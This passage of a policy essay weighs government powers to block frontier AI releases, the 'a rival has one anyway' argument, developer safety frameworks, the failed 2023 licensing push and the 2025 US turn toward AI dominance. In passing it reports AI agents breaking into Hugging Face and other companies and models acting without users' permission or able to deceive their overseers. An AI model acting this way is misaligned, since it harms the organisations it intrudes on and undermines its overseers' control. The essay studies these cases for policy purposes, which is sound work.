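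Under Gottheimer's bill, the admission would make almost no legal difference, because the NSA would review Spruce anyway. The advantage is that a developer could not avoid the review by keeping quiet about its doubts. But the reported scope of the review would not cover a doubt about Spruce's alignment if its hacking and weapons abilities were weak.

### Objections to a power to block

Political favouritism is the most obvious worry after the Fable 5 dispute. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to give written reasons, publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the government, including the President, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future Secretary could probably avoid that restriction by citing a different reason, as Lutnick did with military-intelligence uses.

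The other protections have gaps too. The Secretary, a political appointee, could overrule the department's AI security official. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for one, and it doesn't require provisional orders to be public. It also doesn't stop the Secretary from favouring a developer by not acting. Licensed auditors would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could ignore the referral. Mandatory review is better at preventing such favouritism, because the president's friends and enemies would both have to submit their models.

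Delay is a stronger objection to mandatory review. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in this race, and Gottheimer's bill allows more than eight. Letting a release go ahead when the government misses its deadline protects developers from indefinite delay. But it also means an understaffed agency would approve models by default, a serious weakness if several companies submitted models in the same month.

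Officials will also sometimes stop a model that was safe. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary disclose the information behind an order, say what would end it, and answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The kill switch bill would give a company less recourse, because a petition wouldn't suspend the order and five days without an answer from the Secretary would count as a refusal. The order would have no end date, so the company would depend on the appeals court. Neither bill would compensate a company for a mistaken halt.

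The constitutional objections to an emergency order depend on whether courts treat releasing a model as ordinary business conduct or as speech. If it is business conduct, the order would probably survive a challenge. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine at once and hear the owner afterwards. If it is speech, the order would be harder to defend because of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and that a judge must decide quickly.

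The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A developer would certainly make such a claim, so a judge might still review the order early.

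## The argument that blocking one release changes nothing

An official who clearly has the power to block a model might still decide not to, because people could get something similar from another company. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic made this kind of point about Fable 5 by comparing it with GPT-5.5. If such replies are right in general, blocking a release hurts one developer and protects almost nobody.

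### Marginal risk and the 2024 debate

The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. If the chance of a major AI-assisted attack this year is 2.0% without a model and 2.1% with it, the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Calculating this requires a baseline, which is an assumption about what people could do without the model.

The term spread through a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can retrain them to get around their safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should show how much these models added to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They wanted researchers to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing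 defences, then give evidence of the added risk, judge how easily society could defend against it, and state their uncertainties. Most of the misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked had left out some of this.

The RAND Corporation had published a similar experiment a month earlier. Teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans.

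In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to keep monitoring the models. In practice this put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions.

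### The argument in steps

Kapoor and colleagues were discussing a whole class of models. Applied to a single release, the argument goes like this:

1. A comparable model is already available, or soon will be.
2. The harm depends on whether people can get such a model at all, and hardly on how many there are.
3. So blocking this release would prevent little harm.
4. Blocking it would cost a lot.
5. So the government should let it go ahead.

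The argument that blocking one release changes nothing is a good one for some models. If a new model is weaker at every dangerous task than one that anyone can already download, releasing it gives attackers almost nothing new. Officials can know this without knowing how dangerous either model is, which helps when the models are unverified. But they are least likely to find such a comparison for the most capable new models, because few others match them.

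The claim that a substitute exists is also in tension with the claim that a block does a lot of harm. If attackers can easily switch to a rival's model, so can most customers, and the public loses little. If the blocked model is so much better that customers can't switch, attackers probably can't either. The developer loses sales in both cases, and its country may lose ground to another, but those losses are different from the lost cures or productivity that people usually have in mind.

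### How far behind the rivals are

According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from about four to 14 months. A Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found that the best Chinese open-weight models were only slightly behind the leading closed ones.

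These estimates come from broad measures of ability, so they are only a rough guide to any particular danger. A model that is seven months behind overall could be two months or a year behind at hacking.

The lag that matters also depends on who blocks the release. A company that holds back alone will lose customers to its nearest rival, which may be only weeks behind. The US government could hold back every American developer, so when it considers misuse, it should look at the lag to the nearest developer it can't reach, which is probably Chinese. The argument that blocking one release changes nothing is therefore a better excuse for a company than for a government.

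The lag also depends partly on the release itself. Developers that are behind can catch up through distillation, but they can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use. Blocking a release would probably delay the rivals' version, though nobody has a good estimate of how long the delay would be.

### What a four-month block buys

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and repair teams that have the model can fix 200 a month. In four months, a rival will release an equally good model without safeguards. Attackers will use whichever model they can get first. These numbers are invented. The table measures exposure in flaw-months. A flaw-month is one flaw that stays open for one month while attackers have a model.

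| Decision | Flaws still open when attackers get a model | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone today | 1,000 | 3,000 flaw-months |
| Block for four months, but let repair teams use the model | 200 | 200 flaw-months |
| Block for four months for everyone | 1,000 | 3,000 flaw-months, starting four months later |

If teams repair flaws during the block, a block that lasts only until the rival catches up removes 93% of the exposure. If nobody repairs anything, the block only postpones the problem. The true benefit would be smaller, because real repairs are slower and real attackers can't exploit a thousand flaws at once. Still, this is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing and Daybreak Blue.

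A four-month delay would help much less against biological weapons, because most vaccines take longer than that to develop, test and manufacture. A block would still avoid the added risk while it lasted. If a model adds 0.3 percentage points of risk a year, keeping it off the market for four months avoids 0.1 points in total. Whether that outweighs the drawbacks of a block depends on how bad the harm would be.

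How much four months would help alignment depends on what researchers can do in that time. OpenAI could use it to retrain a model to stop acting without its users' permission, but nobody should expect researchers to develop a method for verifying alignment that quickly.

### Whether a second model adds a second danger

A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one good tool, so taking away one of five equivalent tools barely slows him down. The assumption that harm depends on availability is therefore roughly right for misuse.

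The argument that blocking one release changes nothing is less accurate when the models have safeguards, because each additional model gives an attacker another filter to try. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of having a weakness that lets the attacker through. The chance of success then rises from 5% with one model to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, with ten. This assumes that the weaknesses are independent, but a trick that works on one model often works on others, so the true increase would be smaller.

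The argument that blocking one release changes nothing is mostly wrong for misalignment. A criminal who can't use one model can switch to a rival's, but the rival's model doesn't make a misaligned model behave better. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm was no smaller because Anthropic's models had also broken into companies. If five developers each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%. Blocking one model lowers that to about 3.9%, which removes about a fifth of the risk even though four similar models remain.

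This calculation has two weaknesses. If the blocked model's customers give the same work to an equally unreliable rival, that rival has more opportunities to cause harm and much of the benefit disappears. The block helps more if customers go back to an older, less capable model, as Fable 5's customers could. The blocked model might also be the best aligned of the five, and then customers would move to a less aligned one. An official would need to know how the models compare, and alignment tests are a poor way to find out.

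### Ten releases that each pass

Judging every release by its marginal risk has a further problem, even if officials measure that risk perfectly. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Ten developers release models one after another, and each adds 0.1 points. Every model passes, because the regulator compares it with a world that already contains the previous ones. If the risk was 1% at the start, it is 2% at the end. The regulator has let it double without ever breaking the rule. (The numbers are again invented.)

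A fixed baseline would catch this. If risk is measured against the world before any of the ten releases, the third release brings the total increase to 0.3 points and fails. But the third developer would object that its model is no worse than the first two, and developers would have a reason to rush to release early. A regulator could avoid the rush by dividing the permitted risk among developers in advance, if anyone could measure that risk well enough.

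When the models are perfect substitutes, lowering the limit doesn't help either. The ten together might add a full point of risk, but removing any one would change nothing because the other nine would still be there, so each would pass even a limit of zero. Derek Parfit discussed cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A regulator who agrees would assess the ten releases together.

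American regulation of medical devices shows how a moving baseline can go wrong. Makers can sell many devices without clinical trials if the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which may itself have been cleared in the same way. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the approval of a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, including designs that surgeons had abandoned. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. Its approval relied on comparisons with products whose own safety had often never been properly tested, and a developer who compares one unverified model with another has the same problem.

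### Where developers have adopted the argument

OpenAI's framework uses both kinds of baseline. The threshold for High capability in biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, and the one for speeding up AI research compares it with OpenAI's researchers in 2024. Because those dates are fixed, a rival's release can't make a model fall below either threshold. It can affect the safeguards, though. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the framework says OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) listed this clause among the criticisms of the new framework.

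OpenAI attached four conditions. It must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than none, especially the public announcement. But "more protective than the rival's" is a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI would judge only the risk each adjustment adds, so it could approve a series of small reductions in its safeguards.

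Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would "set the pace" and the careful would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

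The policy now lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals in one column and what it recommends to the whole industry in another. The columns hardly differ for known biological weapons, because the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. They differ most for AI that could greatly accelerate AI research, where Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety. An appendix adds commitments that apply when the company is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

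There is a decent case for this change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. A weaker promise may therefore lead to more honest admissions. Officials would learn more about unverified models but could rely less on the company to hold one back.

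DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer that lets anyone download its models, published the most explicit version of this argument on 3 December 2026. The company sorts its models into three tiers by comparing them with other companies' models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
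|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same, plus documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), before publishing any model, DeepSeek must also test it without the filters that protect the company's website, since those filters don't come with the download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that permission to offer a model on the website doesn't include permission to publish it. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams,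 with outside experts only when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

The futility argument is most convincing at L1, where attackers can already download something stronger. DeepSeek asks for more evidence at L2 and L3, where the argument is weaker. But a model in the L3 tier today could move to L1 next year without becoming any safer, because other companies have released stronger ones.

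Comparing abilities is also a strange way to judge the risk of losing control, and DeepSeek seems aware of this. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. Yet a model can be rated L1 because it is less capable than its rivals and still be more inclined to deceive than any of them.

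It is unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, but gives no reason.

Public rules also compare a model's risks with what is already available. California's SB 53 does not count the risk from information that people can find in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too. The EU Code of Practice exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

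### China, and rules that bind everyone

The best reply to most of the objections above is that American and European laws don't reach Chinese developers. If the US government blocks an American model, foreign customers may adopt a Chinese one and keep using it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese systems are spreading through open weights and aggressive pricing, and that countries that depend on them give the Chinese government leverage. On this view, a block might leave the risk of misuse about the same and shift power to a government that Americans trust less.

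This is a serious drawback, but it is mainly an argument against long halts. A block of a month or two would preserve most of a seven-month lead. It also would not stop the US government from using the model, so blocking a public release would set the military back less than halting training would. The CNAS report also argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not just by how far behind they are. An official who applied that standard to American models would not accept a dangerous one just because China had something similar.

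Chinese developers also may not keep publishing everything. Their open-weight releases have continued, but Tech Policy Press notes that Xi Jinping has called for "security and controllability" as well as openness. An official Chinese framework from 2025 covers catastrophic risks and open-source models in more depth than its predecessor, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. None of this amounts to a ban, and the disappearance of DeepSeek's policy shows how easily a company can change its mind.

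The US government has used the futility argument before. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency defended its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars partly by saying that growing emissions in China and India would cancel out any benefit. The Supreme Court rejected this argument five to four, reasoning that an American reduction "would slow the pace of global emissions increases, no matter what happens elsewhere". The comparison works well for misaligned models, whose risks add up much as emissions do. It works less well for misuse, because a criminal denied one model can use another.

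To reduce misuse, a rule has to cover enough developers that a criminal can't simply switch to another model. Anthropic itself says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, with countries harmonising their standards. If a developer then pointed to a rival, an official could reply that the rival faces the same rule. The Commerce Department could not say this about Fable 5 in June, because its order covered only Anthropic's models.

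## The 2023 calls for licensing, and why no US law followed

Requiring every frontier developer to have a licence would have avoided that problem. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for such a requirement. Senators from both parties liked the idea, but Congress never passed a licensing law. Blaming a lack of political will, as many people do, explains little if the only evidence for it is that Congress did not act.

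### How to tell unwillingness from disagreement

Political will is the readiness to make a decision that is sure to draw blame, even though its benefit is uncertain. An official who blocks a model will anger its developer and its customers, and she may never find out whether she prevented any harm.

An official who refuses to act doesn't necessarily lack the will, because she may honestly think that blocking a model would do more harm than good. One way to find out is to address her stated objection and see what she does next. If a governor rejects a safety bill because it burdens startups, and the sponsor then exempts startups, the governor should sign it if she meant what she said. If she raises a new objection instead, she was probably avoiding the consequences of signing.

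### Which mistakes officials are blamed for

A drug regulator can approve a harmful drug, or it can reject or delay a useful one. Carpenter and Ting give an example of each in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. An FDA epidemiologist linked the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths over about five years. A critic of the FDA estimated that the late approval of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting warn that nobody has confirmed this figure with rigorous statistics. If both estimates are roughly right, the delay caused about as many deaths per year as the approval of Vioxx.

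Politicians have treated the two mistakes very differently. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, but said hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002) that the agency takes so long because "it doesn't want to make visible mistakes".

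The FDA comes under more pressure to avoid delay when the people waiting are organised. AIDS activists protested at its headquarters, and the agency sped up its approval of AIDS drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS, Industry, Congress Put FDA on a Fast Track*. Carpenter found that reviews were shorter for diseases with richer patient organisations and more media coverage, while changes in the party controlling Congress or the presidency made no apparent difference.

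Congress can also change which mistake hurts an agency more. In 1992 it gave the FDA extra money from company fees and set deadlines for its reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that everyone can see a missed deadline and Congress can punish it quickly, while the harm from a rushed approval is uncertain and appears years later. Approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more safety problems once they were on sale. This evidence is observational, and FDA staff disputed an earlier paper by Carpenter on the same subject.

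An agency's mandate can greatly affect how readily its officials hold back a product. Let p be the chance that a product is dangerous, A the blame for letting a dangerous product through, and D the blame for holding back a harmless one. An official who only wants to avoid blame will hold the product back when p × A > (1 − p) × D, or when p > D / (A + D). That threshold is 10% if A is 9 and D is 1, but 90% if A is 1 and D is 9.

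The first pair of numbers roughly fits a drug reviewer who signed the approval. The second roughly fits an American official who worries about an AI model. No law requires her approval for the model, so most people will blame the developer if it causes a disaster, but they will blame her if she uses an unusual power to stop a popular product. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same cautious person could be strict at the FDA and passive about AI. A licensing law would give her a reason to be stricter by making her responsible for approvals.

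### What people asked for in 2023

Altman testified on 16 May before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his opening statement he said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements. He was much firmer when Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do if he could make the rules. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to have the power to revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". The tests would have put the burden of proof on the developer, because a model with an inconclusive result would not have passed.

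But Altman did not want licensing to cover the models of the day, including his own company's. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for much more powerful systems, which might take a long time to arrive. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for a threshold, he suggested models that could help create novel biological agents, or that could persuade or manipulate people.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the kill switch bill three years later, also signed. The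 statement does not mention licences, tests or laws, so signing it did not commit anyone to supporting a bill in Congress.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for legislation on 8 September. An independent body would license developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The framework would therefore have covered GPT-4, which Altman would not have required a licence for. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The framework had no provision for inconclusive tests.

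Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. He and Hawley introduced one, S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would require federal testing but not a passing result.

### What the government did instead

The White House had already announced voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to have models tested by people inside and outside the company before release, and to share information about risks. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

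President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was above outside estimates for any model then on sale. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, so officials had thought about alignment as well as misuse. But they could only require reports, so a developer that reported terrible results could still release its model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

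| Date in 2023 | Proposal or measure | Models covered | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Altman's testimony | Future models above a capability threshold | A licensing agency |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | None specified | Nobody |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | Mostly models stronger than those on sale | The developer |
| 8 September | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Models like GPT-4, and high-risk uses | An oversight body, by refusing a licence |
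| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations | The developer |

### California's veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, include a way to shut the model down, and withhold it from release if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

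OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, as we would expect from a company whose objections were sincere.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected mainly that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

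Other critics said that SB 1047 would hurt startups. Wiener could not have satisfied both them and Newsom, because covering smaller models would have put more startups under the law.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest developers, so his objection about size probably wasn't decisive. The clearest difference from the bill he had vetoed is that SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and contains no release ban of its own. Newsom's defenders can reasonably answer that a narrow scope matters less in a disclosure law, because such a law doesn't promise the public that dangerous models will stay off the market. Even so, the veto is the best evidence of limited political will in this episode, since one person had the authority to accept a release ban and declined.

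### Altman's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. The United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", he said, and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier. When Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked about following Europe into a system of prior approval, Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". (The EU has no such system for general-purpose models.)

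Altman could argue that he had rejected a burdensome European system, not the narrow licence he proposed in 2023. OpenAI's models had also not clearly reached his biological threshold, since the company did not treat one as able to help novices with known biological threats until that July, after the hearing. But he didn't offer the narrow licence again, and he now favoured light federal rules. Three weeks before the hearing, OpenAI had removed persuasion, his other suggested threshold, from the risks that its safety framework tracks. His position did change, though less than the two quotations suggest. The change made licensing harder for senators to support, because they could no longer say that the industry's best-known company wanted it.

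### Testing the explanations

Disagreement among experts is a weaker explanation for the lack of a US law than it seems. Experts did disagree about the risk of extinction, and the witnesses in May 2023 disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted one, while IBM's Christina Montgomery did not. But all three wanted companies to disclose more about their models and assess the models' risks. Congress passed no law on those points either, which suggests that disagreement was not the main obstacle.

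The proposals were vague. Hirono said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, and Altman preferred to send Ossoff his thresholds later. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, noted that the key elements would need to be defined before developers could be licensed. *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports approval before release, lists three urgent priorities and four further steps that should come before regulators apply such approval to frontier models.

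Congress can pass a law before anyone has settled the details. The 1938 drug law required drugs to be safe without specifying what a modern clinical trial should look like, and the FDA worked out much of that later, as a former employee explains in the magazine Asterisk. The White House defined the models its executive order covered less than six months after Altman's testimony. SB 1047 was quite detailed but still failed. Vagueness delayed a federal bill, but someone who wanted a law could have filled in the details.

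The fear that licensing would entrench large companies has theoretical support. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that no company controls and finds that it still favours established firms. The regulator knows these firms better, so it decides on their products sooner, even if their safety reputation is below average. The first products for a given disease also get quicker approval than later ones, even when the later ones are better. And a delay that a large company can absorb may ruin a startup. So even an honest licensing agency might have helped OpenAI, whatever Altman's motives were.

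The usual way to keep licensing from entrenching large companies is to exempt small developers, as Altman proposed to Ossoff and Wiener did with his $100 million threshold. The large companies still opposed Wiener's bill, though they had no reason to fear their own entrenchment. Concern about entrenchment may therefore explain why some legislators and startups opposed licensing, but not most of the lobbying.

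Lobbying probably mattered, though its effect is hard to measure. More than 450 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets. Lobbyists in California failed to stop the legislature from passing a bill but may have persuaded the governor to veto it. Congress had no detailed licensing bill to defeat, so any influence lobbyists had there can only have come earlier, by making legislators reluctant to write one.

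Gridlock, a popular explanation that senators also offered, made a federal licensing law less likely but not impossible. Chris Coons said at the 2023 hearing that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though industry had been asking for one. But Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok in April 2024, about seven weeks after members introduced the bill. In 2025 it made publishing intimate deepfakes without consent a crime, with only two votes against in the House. California had no comparable gridlock, since one party controlled the legislature and the governorship, but it didn't enact a release ban either.

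Unlike the licensing proposals, the deepfake law addressed a harm whose victims could describe what had happened to them. Drug law seems to follow the same pattern. More than 100 people died in 1937 from an untested medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, and Congress required safety review the next year. It strengthened the law in 1962, after thalidomide.

Carpenter doesn't think tragedy alone gave the FDA its powers. As Asterisk summarises his history of the agency, it had wanted more power before 1937, and most of that year's victims were Black men whose deaths got little coverage. The public began to care when an official report described the death of a white girl. In 1962 a reform bill was already failing when a Senate subcommittee leaked the story of Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who had held up thalidomide. The *Washington Post* ran it in July and the bill became law in October. Supporters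 of AI licensing in 2023 had no disaster to point to, and also no finished bill or agency campaigning for the power.

Congress doesn't always need visible harm to act, either. It legislated against TikTok mainly because of what China might do with the app, and much of the government's evidence was classified. TikTok's Chinese owner made it a much easier target than OpenAI.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a visible incident, though not a deadly one. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none had passed by early December. Congress took longer than that to act after the sulfanilamide deaths, so it is too early to say that visible harm made no difference.

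### Whether better tests would have changed the result

Better tests of the models on sale in 2023 would probably have weakened the case for licensing. RAND's experiment on attack planning supported this view, and Altman himself said that current models didn't need a licence. His argument was about models that nobody had built. Senators would have needed a forecast they trusted, because even a perfect test of GPT-4 could not have shown when a dangerous model would arrive.

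Newsom had demanded empirical analysis, and after vetoing SB 1047 he asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. The group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the experts recommended more transparency, independent checks and incident reporting, and California enacted SB 53 that September. More evidence may have helped it pass, but SB 53 also cost developers less than SB 1047 would have, and Anthropic endorsed it. The experts had not recommended licensing, and SB 53 did not introduce it.

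## The US turn from safety oversight to AI dominance

While California settled for a disclosure law, the federal government dropped its main disclosure requirement for AI developers. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, including its reporting requirements. His administration later renamed the government's AI testing body, gave it new tasks, and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In 2026, however, it restricted particular models more forcefully than the Biden administration ever had.

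### What changed in 2025

The revocation is a single item, section 2(ggg), in a longer order, according to a note in the U.S. Code. It was the only federal step that year to remove a legal duty from frontier developers, apart from the Commerce Department's announcement in May that it would rescind the export rule on model weights. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 for regular reports but never finished it, which reduced the effect of the revocation.

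Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

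At a summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). The speech changed no law, but it showed American officials and foreign governments what to expect. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street, praised the speech for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle.

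In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the provision by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53.

In December Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365, called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Attorney General had to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. Commerce had to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list could lose some of their broadband money.

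A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits, funding conditions and a request for new legislation. Frontier AI laws were possible targets because the Commerce Department had to look for state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and most of what SB 53 requires is disclosure. The order promised that the proposed legislation would leave state child safety laws alone, but it made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

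| Date in 2025 | Step | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Law: developers no longer have to report to the government |
| 23 January | Executive Order 14179 | Priorities: agencies must serve "global AI dominance" |
| 11 February | Vance's speech in Paris | Tone |
| 3 June | Commerce turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI | Priorities: a new list of tasks |
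| 1 July | The Senate rejects the moratorium | Nothing, so state laws stay enforceable |
| 23 July | AI Action Plan | Priorities: no new legal duties |
| 11 December | Executive Order 14365 | Priorities: lawsuits and funding conditions against state laws |

### How much testing capacity survived

The AI Safety Institute had only voluntary agreements and no power to limit anyone. Still, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, he complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he added in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

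Under the statement, CAISI's tasks still included those agreements and testing for capabilities that may threaten national security. CAISI would also assess foreign AI systems and international competition, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission". Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School instead saw a pivot from long-term risk to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (Carvao, 2025). Both are probably right, since the testing continued but its purpose changed.

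Under its task list, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Read strictly, this excludes risks that nobody can demonstrate or rule out, which is usually the case with alignment. The list also mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in systems made by adversaries. CAISI's remit would therefore clearly cover a Chinese model that concealed what it was doing, but would cover an American one only if testers read the list broadly.

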